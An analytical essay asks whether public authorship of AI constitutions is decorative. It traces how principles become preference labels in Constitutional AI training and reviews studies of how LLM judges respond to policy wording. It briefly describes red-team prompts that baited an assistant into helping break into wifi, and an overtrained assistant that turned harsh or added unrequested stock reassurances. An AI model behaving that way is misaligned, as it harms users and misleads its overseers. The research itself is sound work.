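# Is public authorship of AI constitutions decorative if feedback models ignore the wording?

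## How written principles become training signals

An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers call theirs a specification. A principle can be as short as an instruction to prefer the less harmful of two answers, and a constitution can run to dozens of pages on honesty, safety and the treatment of users. Companies write most of these documents themselves, but since 2023 a few have also tried public authorship, in which members of the public propose principles, vote on them or deliberate over the text. How much the public's text shapes the finished model depends on a technical step that most participants never see. In the best-known training method, a second AI model, called the feedback model, uses the principles to judge candidate answers, and the model in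 training learns from those judgments.

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up grammar and facts, along with habits of judgement that nobody selected one by one. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. For years the standard technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid workers compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the separate model scores highly.

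Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic noted in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that reinforcement learning from human feedback needs tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to grasp their combined effect. They kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's verdicts, guided by a short list of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the civic case for the change, arguing that the public can understand and debate a list far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. The same advantage attracted people interested in public authorship, since citizens can write principles but cannot sensibly write a hundred thousand labels.

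### From a citizen's sentence to a principle

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on principles supplied by about a thousand US adults. Its procedure shows how a participant's statement, such as "The AI should not take sides," would be handled before training began.

Before the public contributes, the organisers choose whom to ask and write 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own list, to show participants what a usable contribution looks like. Moderators then remove duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and any they consider irrelevant, and reword some of the unclear ones. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. A statement about taking sides would probably survive, unless someone else had already submitted a near copy.

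The participants then vote on the statements, so the public does have a say here, though under a rule the organisers chose. Software sorts the voters into opinion groups, estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies those probabilities to get a score. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which would just miss the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers set that cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and admitting the most widely supported public ideas until they had 95. They reasoned that a constitution of similar length and density was less likely to disrupt the training algorithms, which they had not modified.

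If the sentence meets the threshold, researchers merge it with similar ones and rewrite it as an instruction that begins "Choose the response that". For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The invented sentence could become "takes sides least" or "is most neutral", or it could be merged into a principle from the real exercise, which asks for the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". These wordings differ in substance. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an objective answer takes a side, while a refusal to answer does not. Huang and colleagues list selection, merging and rewording among the researchers' own degrees of freedom, and say that each one threatens the claim that the final text represents what the public wanted.

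### Critique and revision

Training under the 2022 method starts from an assistant trained mainly to be helpful, so it complies with harmful requests. The researchers give it prompts from red teaming, an exercise in which people try to bait a model into harmful output. In one example, the user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The training software then adds a critique request, drawn at random from a set of sixteen principles, and the model criticises its own answer. A matching revision request follows, and the model rewrites the answer to advise against the intrusion. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle four times for each of 182,831 prompts, with a new random draw each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model generated the rest. The researchers then trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful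 ones.

A principle from the public that tells a model to choose between responses can't be used in the critique and revision stage, where there is only one response. Someone has to rewrite it as a pair of requests, such as "Identify ways in which the last response takes sides" and "Rewrite the response so that it no longer does." "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) uses one list of principles for this stage and another for the stage that compares responses. It describes both as ad hoc choices made for research purposes, which a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop.

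"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports two observations that bear on how closely a model follows the text. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revised answers were generally less harmful. And when the researchers varied the number of principles in the pool, the harmlessness scores of the revisions barely changed, although they expected a larger pool to produce more varied answers. This may mean that the model already had a working idea of harmlessness and needed only a slight prompt to apply it. The evidence for this is thin, since all the principles concerned harm and many were close to paraphrases of one another. A model might treat a principle on a different subject quite differently.

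### The feedback model's verdict

The model from the first stage now answers each prompt twice. A feedback model, in 2022 usually a pretrained model without assistant training, receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from the second list of sixteen, and the two answers marked A and B. It has to complete the phrase "The answer is", and the researchers take the probability it gives each letter and rescale the two to sum to one. If the feedback model puts 0.60 on A and 0.20 on B, with the rest on other words, the preference label is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 in favour of A.

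Say the prompt asks whether a town should close its centre to cars. Answer A sets out the arguments for and against, answer B recommends closure and gives reasons, and the public's sentence is drawn at random as the principle for comparing them. The feedback model gives A a label of 0.75, and that number is all the next step receives from the sentence. On another draw, the feedback model would have judged the same pair by a different principle, perhaps the one that asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

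The company's choices affect the number. It selects the feedback model, supplies the prompts, and writes the worked examples that precede the question, each with its own principle and pair of answers. The 2022 method used red-team prompts, most of which, such as a request for help with a neighbour's wifi, have little to do with neutrality. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that nothing in the method checks whether the drawn principle applies to the case, so the feedback model returns a label even when it doesn't. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts for their public constitution as for Anthropic's, and concede that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better.

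Even where the principle applies, the feedback model has to interpret it. He et al. identify critique and preference judgement as the two steps at which a model interprets principles as a judge interprets a statute. They note that under a rule to minimise harm, a model might unpredictably switch between counting only physical injury and also counting damage to reputation.

Random drawing has a practical justification, since Bai and colleagues found that labels from a mixture of principles gave noticeably more robust results than labels from a single one. But it dilutes each author's influence. With sixteen principles and equal odds, each principle is used for about 11,400 of the 182,831 harmlessness labels. And because the feedback model considers one principle at a time, no one decides what should happen when two of them conflict. Labels that favour neutrality and labels that favour moral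 firmness end up in the same dataset. Huang's team kept this approach and acknowledged that it left trade-offs between principles to the model.

### The preference model and reinforcement learning

Up to this point the words of the principle have been in some model's prompt. Now they drop out. The developer trains a preference model on the prompts, the pairs of answers and the labels, without the principles that produced the labels. The preference model gives every answer a score, r, and in the usual formulation the scores imply a probability that A beats B:

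P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores. The developer can widen or narrow these gaps. In one variant, the 2022 team had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose, which pushed its labels close to 0 or 1. Training on those labels taught the assistant to give more extreme responses, so the researchers clamped every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. After clamping, even the firmest verdict corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.4.

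The 2022 preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so one of the sixteen harmlessness principles accounts for roughly 3.6 per cent of all the comparisons. A principle's influence can be larger or smaller than that share suggests. A few thousand labels can matter a good deal on a subject that no other label covers, but they add nothing if the feedback model would have given the same verdicts without the principle.

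In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also chooses the prompts for this step. The 2022 team added 491,142 model-generated red-team prompts and 474,300 for helpfulness. The assistant learns from revised answers in the first stage and from scores in the second, and never trains on the text of a principle.

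When the team ran this step for too long, the assistant became harsh with users or closed its answers with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", although none of the principles called for this. The decision about when to stop training therefore also shapes behaviour, and the company then tests the model and decides whether to release it. In the team's own evaluation, crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. The wording of the principles may have contributed to this result. The researchers rewrote several principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers and thought the behaviour improved, but they report no measurement of the effect.

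### Who writes constitutions now

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It names five people from the company as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. The document generally favours cultivated judgement over strict rules and describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models. It covers only mainline, general-access models, so some specialised ones fall outside it.

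OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group from across its departments approves the final version.

The public has had a smaller part. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, ran the exercise that Huang's team describes. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic's 79-page constitution of 2026 does not mention the exercise and that the public had no say in the new text. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to prompts the company had selected. They did not draft or vote on any wording. Researchers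 and a reasoning model turned the disagreements between these rankings and the Model Spec into proposed amendments, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI did not ask the participants to confirm the final proposals.

The details of the 2022 procedure are out of date. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* states that the company's approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023 and that the new document is used at several stages of training. Claude models use it to generate conversations, example answers, material that explains the constitution, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings resemble the old preference labels, but the announcement does not specify how much weight they carry relative to the other data. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says that no single method teaches everything in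 it. OpenAI also declines to present the document as a full account of its training. An outsider can therefore follow a sentence step by step through the published 2022 method, but only partly through the systems these companies run today.

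## The argument that public authorship is decorative

Under the published 2022 method, a sentence that the public writes reaches the model in training mainly as preference labels. If those labels would have come out much the same whatever the sentence said, its authors have shaped a document and very little else. The argument that public authorship is decorative starts from this possibility and has five premises:

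1. The authors of a constitution influence a model's values only if the model's behaviour depends on what they wrote.
2. The text acts on the model's behaviour through the feedback model's preference labels.
3. Those labels barely depend on the text.
4. What the labels do depend on is the feedback model's own training and developer choices, such as which feedback model to use and which prompts to train on.
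5. Participation without influence is symbolic.

Therefore, public authorship of an AI constitution is decorative.

If the feedback model's labels would be the same whatever the constitution's wording, the argument would hold even if a representative and well-informed assembly wrote an excellent text and the developer used every word of it in training. The argument does not fault the constitution or the people who organised its drafting.

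### How the premises fit together

Behaviour "depends" on a text (premise 1) only if a different text would have led to different behaviour. Suppose a citizens' panel asks for a polite assistant and the finished model is polite. Most assistants are polite anyway, so the model might have been polite whatever the panel asked for. Research on citizen participation in public policy faces the same problem. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, reviews the usual method, in which researchers look for citizens' ideas in later policy documents and count the matches as influence. Vrydagh objects that a match is only a correlation, because the idea may have come from a lobby or the decision-makers may have held it all along. If a model behaves as its public constitution prescribes, that is similarly weak evidence that the public influenced it.

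Premise 2, that the text acts through preference labels, is incomplete even for the 2022 method, in which principles also guide critique and revision. Companies have since found other uses for their constitutions in training. A conclusion about the whole model therefore requires a further premise: either the labels are the only route, or the text has just as little effect through the other routes. Without that premise, the argument shows only that the public's words do nothing when a feedback model compares answers.

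The argument depends mainly on premise 3, the claim that the text has little effect on the labels. This is an empirical claim, and it may be true of one feedback model and false of another. To test it, a researcher has to keep the questions and candidate answers fixed and change only the principles. Kundu and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this kind in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained two preference models on the same questions and answer pairs, but used a different set of principles to label the pairs for each model.

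The labels that matter are those the developer trains on, after any adjustment. The 2022 team capped labels at 0.6, so a principle that raised the feedback model's verdict for answer A from 0.70 to 0.95 would have left the training label at 0.60. The feedback model would have responded strongly to the wording, but that response would not have affected the model being trained.

The conclusion follows without premise 4. Public authorship would be just as decorative if the labels were random as if they reflected the feedback model's training. Premise 4 adds a claim about who has the influence that the public lacks. It can also be true while premise 3 is false, because a label can depend at once on the principle, the model that applies it and the choice of prompts. Evidence that feedback models differ from one another therefore doesn't show that any of them ignores the text.

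### Three things "decorative" can mean

Someone who calls a public constitution decorative may mean that the text has no effect at all. In the earlier question about closing a town centre to cars, the feedback model gave the balanced answer, A, a label of 0.75 under the principle about taking sides. If it also gave A 0.75 when the principle asked for the response that takes sides most, and when the prompt contained no principle, the public's sentence would have had no effect. This claim requires premise 3 with "barely" replaced by "not at all", and it requires the labels to be the only route from text to behaviour. One kind of principle that reliably reversed the verdicts when researchers replaced it with its opposite would be enough to refute it.

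A second possibility is that the text has an effect too small to matter. Say the label for A is 0.75 with the public's principle and 0.72 without it. By the formula that links labels to the preference model's scores, the gap between the two answers' scores grows from about 0.94 to about 1.10, and A is preferred either way. For this meaning, premise 3 can stand as written, but premise 1 has to allow for degrees, so that a slight dependence gives a slight influence. The argument also needs a threshold for what matters, and a single average won't supply one. Three changed verdicts in every hundred may be trivial if they are scattered across cookery and homework, but if all three concern abortion, the public may have decided the one subject it cared about. Training can also enlarge or erase a small difference in the labels.

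People can disagree about the size of the same effect. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, reports an evaluation in Montréal of an image generator tuned on comparisons gathered with 30 community organisations. In 2,100 judgements between the tuned model and the original, residents favoured the tuned model in 700 and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The community's influence could be called modest, since more than half of the judgements expressed no preference, but it would be equally fair to say that residents who expressed a preference chose the tuned model 70 per cent of the time.

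Public authorship can also be called decorative if the public's text has an effect, but the same one the developer's own text would have had. Suppose the public wants the most respectful response, and the company's list already favours the one a wise and polite person would give. The feedback model follows both lists, and would have favoured rude answers if either had told it to, but swapping one list for the other hardly changes the labels.

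There is some reason to think public authorship is decorative. The public constitution from the exercise Huang's team ran overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half, which Abiri, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, describes instead as 50 per cent divergence. Vrydagh calls citizens' influence "continuous" when they propose exactly what decision-makers already plan, and "enriching" when they add small changes to the plan. It is "innovating" if the proposal is new, "shifting" if it radically changes the policy's course and "inhibiting" if it persuades decision-makers to drop a plan. Ideas on which the public and the company already agreed belong in the first two groups.

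The same pattern appears in ordinary politics. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* examines whether each decision would have occurred without the Berlin Climate Citizens' Assembly. Only a small share of the assembly's proposals influenced policy. Many had no impact because they overlapped with existing or planned policies.

Redundancy of this sort probably doesn't make authorship decorative. The model's behaviour does depend on what the public wrote, so the public has influence under premise 1 as it stands, and premise 3 is false. To reach the conclusion, a critic has to replace premise 1 with a stricter one, that authors have influence only if the model differs from the one the developer would have built alone. That seems too strict. A citizen who votes with a large majority doesn't change the result, but that doesn't make the vote decorative, since the citizen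 could have voted the other way. The charge is stronger if the developer would have removed any idea that departed from its own. Vrydagh describes this as cherry-picking, and it can be detected by tracking what happens to proposals that differ from the developer's ideas.

If a model trained on the public's text differs greatly from one trained on the developer's, and everything else is equal, all three versions of the charge fail. If the two models don't differ, the feedback model may have ignored both texts, or it may have followed two texts with the same requirements.

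### When participation is symbolic

The last premise moves from a fact about training to a judgement about politics, and its key word has a history in writing on citizen participation. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969), who had advised the US government on Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, contrasted the "empty ritual" of taking part with "the real power needed to affect the outcome of the process". She arranged the range between them as eight rungs, ranked by how far citizens determine the end product.

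The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy. She calls them non-participation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism. Citizens can hear and be heard, and with placation they can also advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, where citizens negotiate with officials; delegated power, where they hold most of the seats; and citizen control, where they run the programme themselves.

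In her account, consultation is tokenism because it doesn't assure citizens that anyone will act on their views, though officials sometimes do. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed with them to set up credit institutions instead. This still counts as consultation on the ladder, even though it changed the outcome.

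Premise 5 therefore needs to define symbolic participation by its effect on the outcome. Participation is symbolic when its organisers present it as shaping an outcome that would have been the same whatever the participants contributed. Denver does not meet this definition, but a New Haven meeting that Arnstein also describes comes much closer. Officials there asked hundreds of residents to vote by show of hands on items, such as a health clinic, in a proposal that was already complete, and an observer compared the exercise to asking who favours motherhood.

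A public constitution can give citizens control over the document without control over the model, though the ladder treats the two as one. If an assembly had the final say over every word and the developer promised to train on the text unchanged, the assembly's control over the document would put it on one of the top rungs. But Arnstein ranks citizens by their power over the end product, which here is the model, and the assembly has no such power if the labels ignore the document. Its position would then resemble that of the neighbourhood councils she places at the bottom. Their members, who she notes had no technical advisers of their own, signed a proposal for a service centre and found out after it opened that it only referred residents to the same old agencies. The council members had been misled, but a developer could act in complete good faith and still leave the assembly without power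 over the model.

In AI research, empty participation is usually called "participation washing". In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned the field against it, having seen it in international development, corporate product design and city planning. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, which they define as long-term partnership. They write that consultation can become a performance when experts run workshops because a permit requires them and then disregard what people say.

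Their concept is wider than premise 5 requires, since it also covers exploitation. People who solve reCAPTCHA puzzles to prove they are human supply labels that improve image models. Sloane and colleagues' 2022 version adds the example of contractors whom Google sent out to collect selfies from members of minority groups for nominal rewards. All these people influence a model without having any say in it, whereas people who write a decorative constitution would have a say but no influence.

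Birhane, Isaac and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Power to the People?*, identify co-optation and confusion with other activities as risks of participatory AI. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes how researchers have sorted AI projects by the rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and how one group built the ladder into a framework for analysing 80 research papers. According to *The Right to AI* (2025), AI developers usually do no more than inform or consult users. Open Future's *Friction in AI Governance* argues that sets of ethical principles may also be a performance with little bearing on decisions about AI.

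In most of these accounts, the failure is that people do not listen, and the natural remedy is to require them to. In the argument about feedback models, the failure comes later, when the models apply the text. A law that forced a company to adopt the public's text word for word would not help if the models produced the same labels anyway.

### Who holds which part

No one in this literature appears to have made the whole argument. Its parts come from writers with different purposes, some of whom would reject the conclusion.

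The closest technical support for premise 4 comes from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took three datasets that record which of two answers was preferred, had language models propose principles to explain the choices, and measured how well the resulting constitutions reproduced those choices. They then kept the principles fixed and varied the method of applying them. A language model that read the whole list and gave a verdict agreed with a simple majority vote across the principles on only 73 per cent of comparisons, where random guessing would agree on 50 per cent.

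The researchers also asked different models to apply the same single principle. When two models both considered it relevant, they favoured the same answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when one model repeated the comparison. Most of the disagreement between models can therefore be explained by the inconsistency of a single model, and the remaining eight points or so reflect differences in how models interpret the words. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of a constitution's apparent accuracy "belongs to the judge's implicit policy".

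This is good evidence that the choice of feedback model matters, but it has little bearing on premise 3, because the principles stayed the same while the models changed. One finding suggests that wording matters too. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73 to 78 per cent after the researchers filtered and rewrote the principles, as one would expect if better principles left the model less to decide, though the margins of error overlap. The paper is about explaining preference data and draws no conclusion about public legitimacy.

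Kundu and colleagues are an earlier source for the part of premise 4 about training. They experimented with a very general principle about what is good for humanity, and in a passage quoted in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* they concede that this leaves the interpretation to the AI system. They expect the interpretation to be culture-bound and presumably determined "in some complex way by the distribution of pretraining data". This is a conjecture about a principle that was vague by design. A more specific instruction, such as never to reveal a user's home address, leaves much less for pretraining to determine.

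Huang and colleagues draw on a distinction between inclusion and participation. People whose writing ends up in the pretraining data are included in the model, but they had no meaningful part in deciding how it should behave. Defenders of public constitutions therefore can't answer the argument by pointing out that ordinary people wrote most of that data.

The sharpest advocates of the half of premise 4 that concerns developers are outside computer science. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, an article for the legal and policy site Lawfare, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that Anthropic's constitution obscures who holds power over its Claude models. They say that describing Claude as a good and wise agent draws attention away from the corporation that builds, configures and sells it, and that the word "constitution" borrows the authority of public law for a text that the company drafts, puts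 into practice and revises by itself. They point out that contracts and usage policies, not the constitution, bind developers and users. Asked whether the constitution would govern Claude in US military use, a company spokesperson said that models for the military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

Klaassen and Schroeder do not discuss feedback models, and they call the text a training and steering guide, which implies that it has some effect. They object that a company wrote it, but they also observe that under a state constitution different groups of people write, enforce and interpret the laws. By that standard, a public that wrote Claude's constitution would take over one of the three functions, and Anthropic would keep the other two. This argument reaches a conclusion close to premise 4 without any finding about labels, and it would hold even if feedback models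 followed every principle exactly.

The argument mainly targets the proposal in Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) that ordinary people should write the founding document for AI training in their jurisdiction through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Abiri agrees with the Lawfare critics that a company cannot make its own rules legitimate by publishing them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) claims that people accept law because they can see it as theirs, and that they could accept AI rules for the same reason if a public body adopted the rules, published its reasons and kept the rules open to amendment. Abiri's definition requires that the rules bind the model, and Premise 3 is a reason to doubt that training can achieve this. Abiri answers in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the public exercise of 2023 produced a measurably different model,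 so the dispute depends partly on how much that experiment can prove.

The original proposal includes a partial defence in the form of "AI courts", public bodies that would decide example cases to show how the principles apply. These cases would guide training alongside the text. A feedback model given decided cases has less freedom to fall back on its default preferences than one given a single sentence, but whether it would use the cases any better than it uses the sentence would also have to be tested.

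In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that citizens and developers continuously revise a national AI constitution. They acknowledge that the capabilities of the model giving AI feedback limit the quality of that feedback, but they leave the point in dispute as an explicit assumption: "we assume for now that it is possible to align language models" to a document of declared values. They place most of the citizens' input at the level of tokenism on Arnstein's ladder and leave binding decisions to a deliberative body. They also concede that participation washing, by which they mean this body ignoring what citizens contribute, is hard to prevent by design.

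Their assumption also shapes what they measure. To test whether hostile participants could corrupt the process, they simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, and scored each run by its "effective alignment", the share of adopted provisions that are not harmful. The score describes the document, and they trained no model on the result. A high score is encouraging about the models that would follow if labels respond well to text, but if premise 3 is true, a constitution could score perfectly and leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

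## How much feedback models respond to the principles they are given

Since 2024, several teams have run experiments that bear on premise 3, the claim that preference labels barely depend on the constitution's text. Most of these experiments used large language model (LLM) judges, which grade finished answers or sort messages into safe and unsafe. A feedback model is an LLM judge whose judgments become training data, so the results are relevant to public constitutions, although none of the tasks matches constitutional training exactly.

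### Counting changed verdicts

The usual measure is the flip rate. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, define it for N items and two versions of the instructions, s and s′:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1{ f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s) }

Here f(xᵢ | s) is the judge's verdict on item i under instructions s. Each item adds 1 to the sum if its two verdicts differ and 0 if they match, so a judge that changes 50 verdicts in 1,000 has a flip rate of 5 per cent.

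Some of those 50 might have changed anyway, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, even when set to pick the most probable word every time. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, sent identical prompts to their judges three times at this setting. Between 0.7 and 6.8 per cent of the pairs of verdicts disagreed, depending on the model. They subtract this rerun rate from the flip rate and treat the remainder, the excess flip rate, as the effect of the instructions.

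An apparent effect of wording can vanish after subtracting the rate at which a model changes its verdicts on an identical prompt. When a safety policy was reworded without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed roughly 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts. But it changed 6.8 per cent when the prompt stayed the same, and the excess across all the rewordings was 1.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

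Checking how often judges repeat their own scores under an unchanged rubric can reveal differences in how much they respond to a changed one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had judges score summaries from 1 to 5, then renumbered the scale so that 1 meant excellent, and converted the new scores back for comparison. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 gave the same score under both numberings for 82 per cent of the summaries, and Google's Gemma-4-31B did so for 81 per cent. But when the numbering stayed the same, Gemma repeated 98 per cent of its scores and gpt-5.4 only 86 per cent. Renumbering therefore lowered agreement by 17 points for Gemma and only 4 for gpt-5.4.

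A flip rate counts a change in the wrong direction the same as a change in the right one, and it misses any change that does not cross the midpoint. For example, a principle that moves a preference label from 0.58 to 0.52 alters the training data without flipping the verdict. A flip rate near zero is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the wording has little effect.

### Agreement and neglect

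Clifford and colleagues define a principle's coverage as the share of comparisons to which it applies, and they measure it by letting the model answer "not applicable". For example, one principle from the 2023 public exercise asks for the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". If a researcher has 1,000 pairs of answers and this principle applies to 400 of them, its coverage is 40 per cent. The other 600 pairs concern matters such as recipes and spreadsheet formulas, where neither answer is more objective than the other.

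Two feedback models, A and B, each label 1,000 pairs without a principle and then again with one. For each model, 30 labels change between the two runs, but 20 change when the original prompt is rerun without the principle. The principle therefore seems to account for about 10 labels in 1,000, and a researcher could easily conclude that both models ignore it.

The researcher then runs an inversion test, replacing the principle with its opposite, a request for the most biased and least objective response, and comparing the new labels with those under the original principle.

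| Change to the prompt | Labels that change, model A | Labels that change, model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Principle added | 30 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Principle inverted | 340 of the 400 relevant pairs | 20 of the 400 relevant pairs |

A's default preferences already agreed with the principle, so adding it changed almost no labels. If the public had asked for the opposite, A would have labelled 85 per cent of the relevant pairs the other way. B gives nearly the same labels whatever the principle says. If its random changes are spread evenly across the 1,000 pairs, about eight of its 20 reversals are noise, and the text of the principle caused perhaps a dozen.

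If B's defaults also happen to favour objective answers, citizens who see only the finished model may be unable to tell A from B. But if the public amended the principle, only A's labels would change.

A similar problem complicates audits of published specifications. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model wrote prompts to test each statement in a document, and judges decided whether the models' answers complied. Anthropic's models were more compliant overall even with OpenAI's specification, which Anthropic presumably did not train them on. High compliance can therefore come from values the companies share rather than from the particular document.

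Comparing scores across the three documents cannot show how much judges respond to the text either. When each company's model answered the prompts for its own document and judged the answers, Anthropic's model scored 82 per cent, OpenAI's 76 and Google's 64. The prompts also differed, with 980 for Anthropic's document, 920 for OpenAI's and 460 for Google's. The gaps may reflect harder prompts, vaguer statements or a stricter judge.

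Individual statements in the same study are more informative because some of them require behaviour that not every company favours. OpenAI's specification says refusals should be about a sentence long and never preachy. The GPT models did well on this and the Claude models did badly. In one example, three judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own refusal broke the rule, so a judge can evidently apply a rule that it doesn't follow itself.

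Judges can also follow a text too closely. Another statement in OpenAI's specification tells the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR would prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these failures to the statement's narrow wording. The finding counts against the view that judges always fall back on their own idea of good conduct.

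An inversion test works only if the inverted principle makes the other answer correct, which an instruction merely to disregard objectivity would not do. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a design that checks for this. It reverses example choices from a user's history instead of a written principle, and leaves the candidate answers unchanged. The researchers keep a reversal only if every user who fits the new history would prefer the other answer, and they count only cases in which the model's verdict before the reversal was correct. With those filters, an unchanged verdict means the model failed to respond to the reversal.

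The paraphrase test checks that verdicts stay the same when a principle's wording changes but its meaning does not, as when "is prohibited from" replaces "must not". The public agreed on a meaning, so the staff who turn its sentences into training instructions should not be able to change the labels by accident. Model B would pass this test easily, and Weng and colleagues make the same point about judges that disregard a policy altogether. A good feedback model needs a high score on inversion and a low one on paraphrase. If a study reports only the paraphrase score, a model that ignores the principles can appear reliable, and if it reports only the inversion score, an unstable model can appear to follow them.

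### When the policy changes

Redgate, Bean and Mahdi (2024) found mixed results in an early comparison, *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback*. One copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor and another played a patient. A third copy, the critic, read the conversation and advised the doctor model, which then tried again. The critic was given a detailed guide to communicating with patients, a shorter text on empathy, a general instruction to advise a doctor, or no constitution.

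In the experiment, 215 people compared the resulting conversations. They rated those shaped by the detailed guide higher on building a relationship, sharing decisions and responding to emotions, but lower than the conversations without a constitution on helping patients manage their treatment. The general instruction did no better than no constitution on any of the six measures. This is weak evidence that the critic neglected the instruction, which was only to "give feedback as you see fit" and so contained hardly any principle to follow. The experiment also used just two conversations per text, so chance could account for some of the differences.

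Later studies hold many more items fixed and change only the text. Weng and colleagues gave judges a written safety policy and records of what an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, had done. The judges had to label each record safe or unsafe. A strict and a lenient version of the policy covered the same kinds of risk, but the strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations". The researchers also made changes that should have had no effect, such as moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning.

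| Judge | Verdicts that differ on a rerun (%) | Excess flips when exceptions move (%) | Flips from strict to lenient policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 32.0 |

When the policy changed from strict to lenient, the five judges changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe, as they should. Judges that ignored the text could not have produced that pattern, so it is strong evidence against the absolute version of premise 3, at least for verdicts of this kind.

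It is harder to say whether the judges changed the right number of verdicts. The records came with human labels under a strict and a lenient reading, and those labels differed on half of the records in the researchers' main sample. If the 200 records in this test had the same mix, about 100 verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed 141 and Claude Haiku 64. This comparison is rough because the human labels belong to the original collection and not to these two policies, but it suggests that a judge can change too many verdicts.

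Even for the judges most sensitive to layout, the lenient policy changed about five times as many verdicts as moving the exceptions did. Weng and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

A smaller comparison within the study is more troubling for public authorship. It changed only "must not" to "should avoid", the sort of edit a citizens' panel might debate at length. The excess flip rate ranged from −2.5 per cent, meaning fewer changes than a rerun produced, to 6.1 per cent. For all four smaller judges, moving the exceptions had a larger effect than softening the verb. With those judges, an editor who tidied the layout after the panel finished could have changed more verdicts than the panel did. GPT-5.6-sol, the one large judge, did not show this pattern and made no more changes than usual when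 the layout changed.

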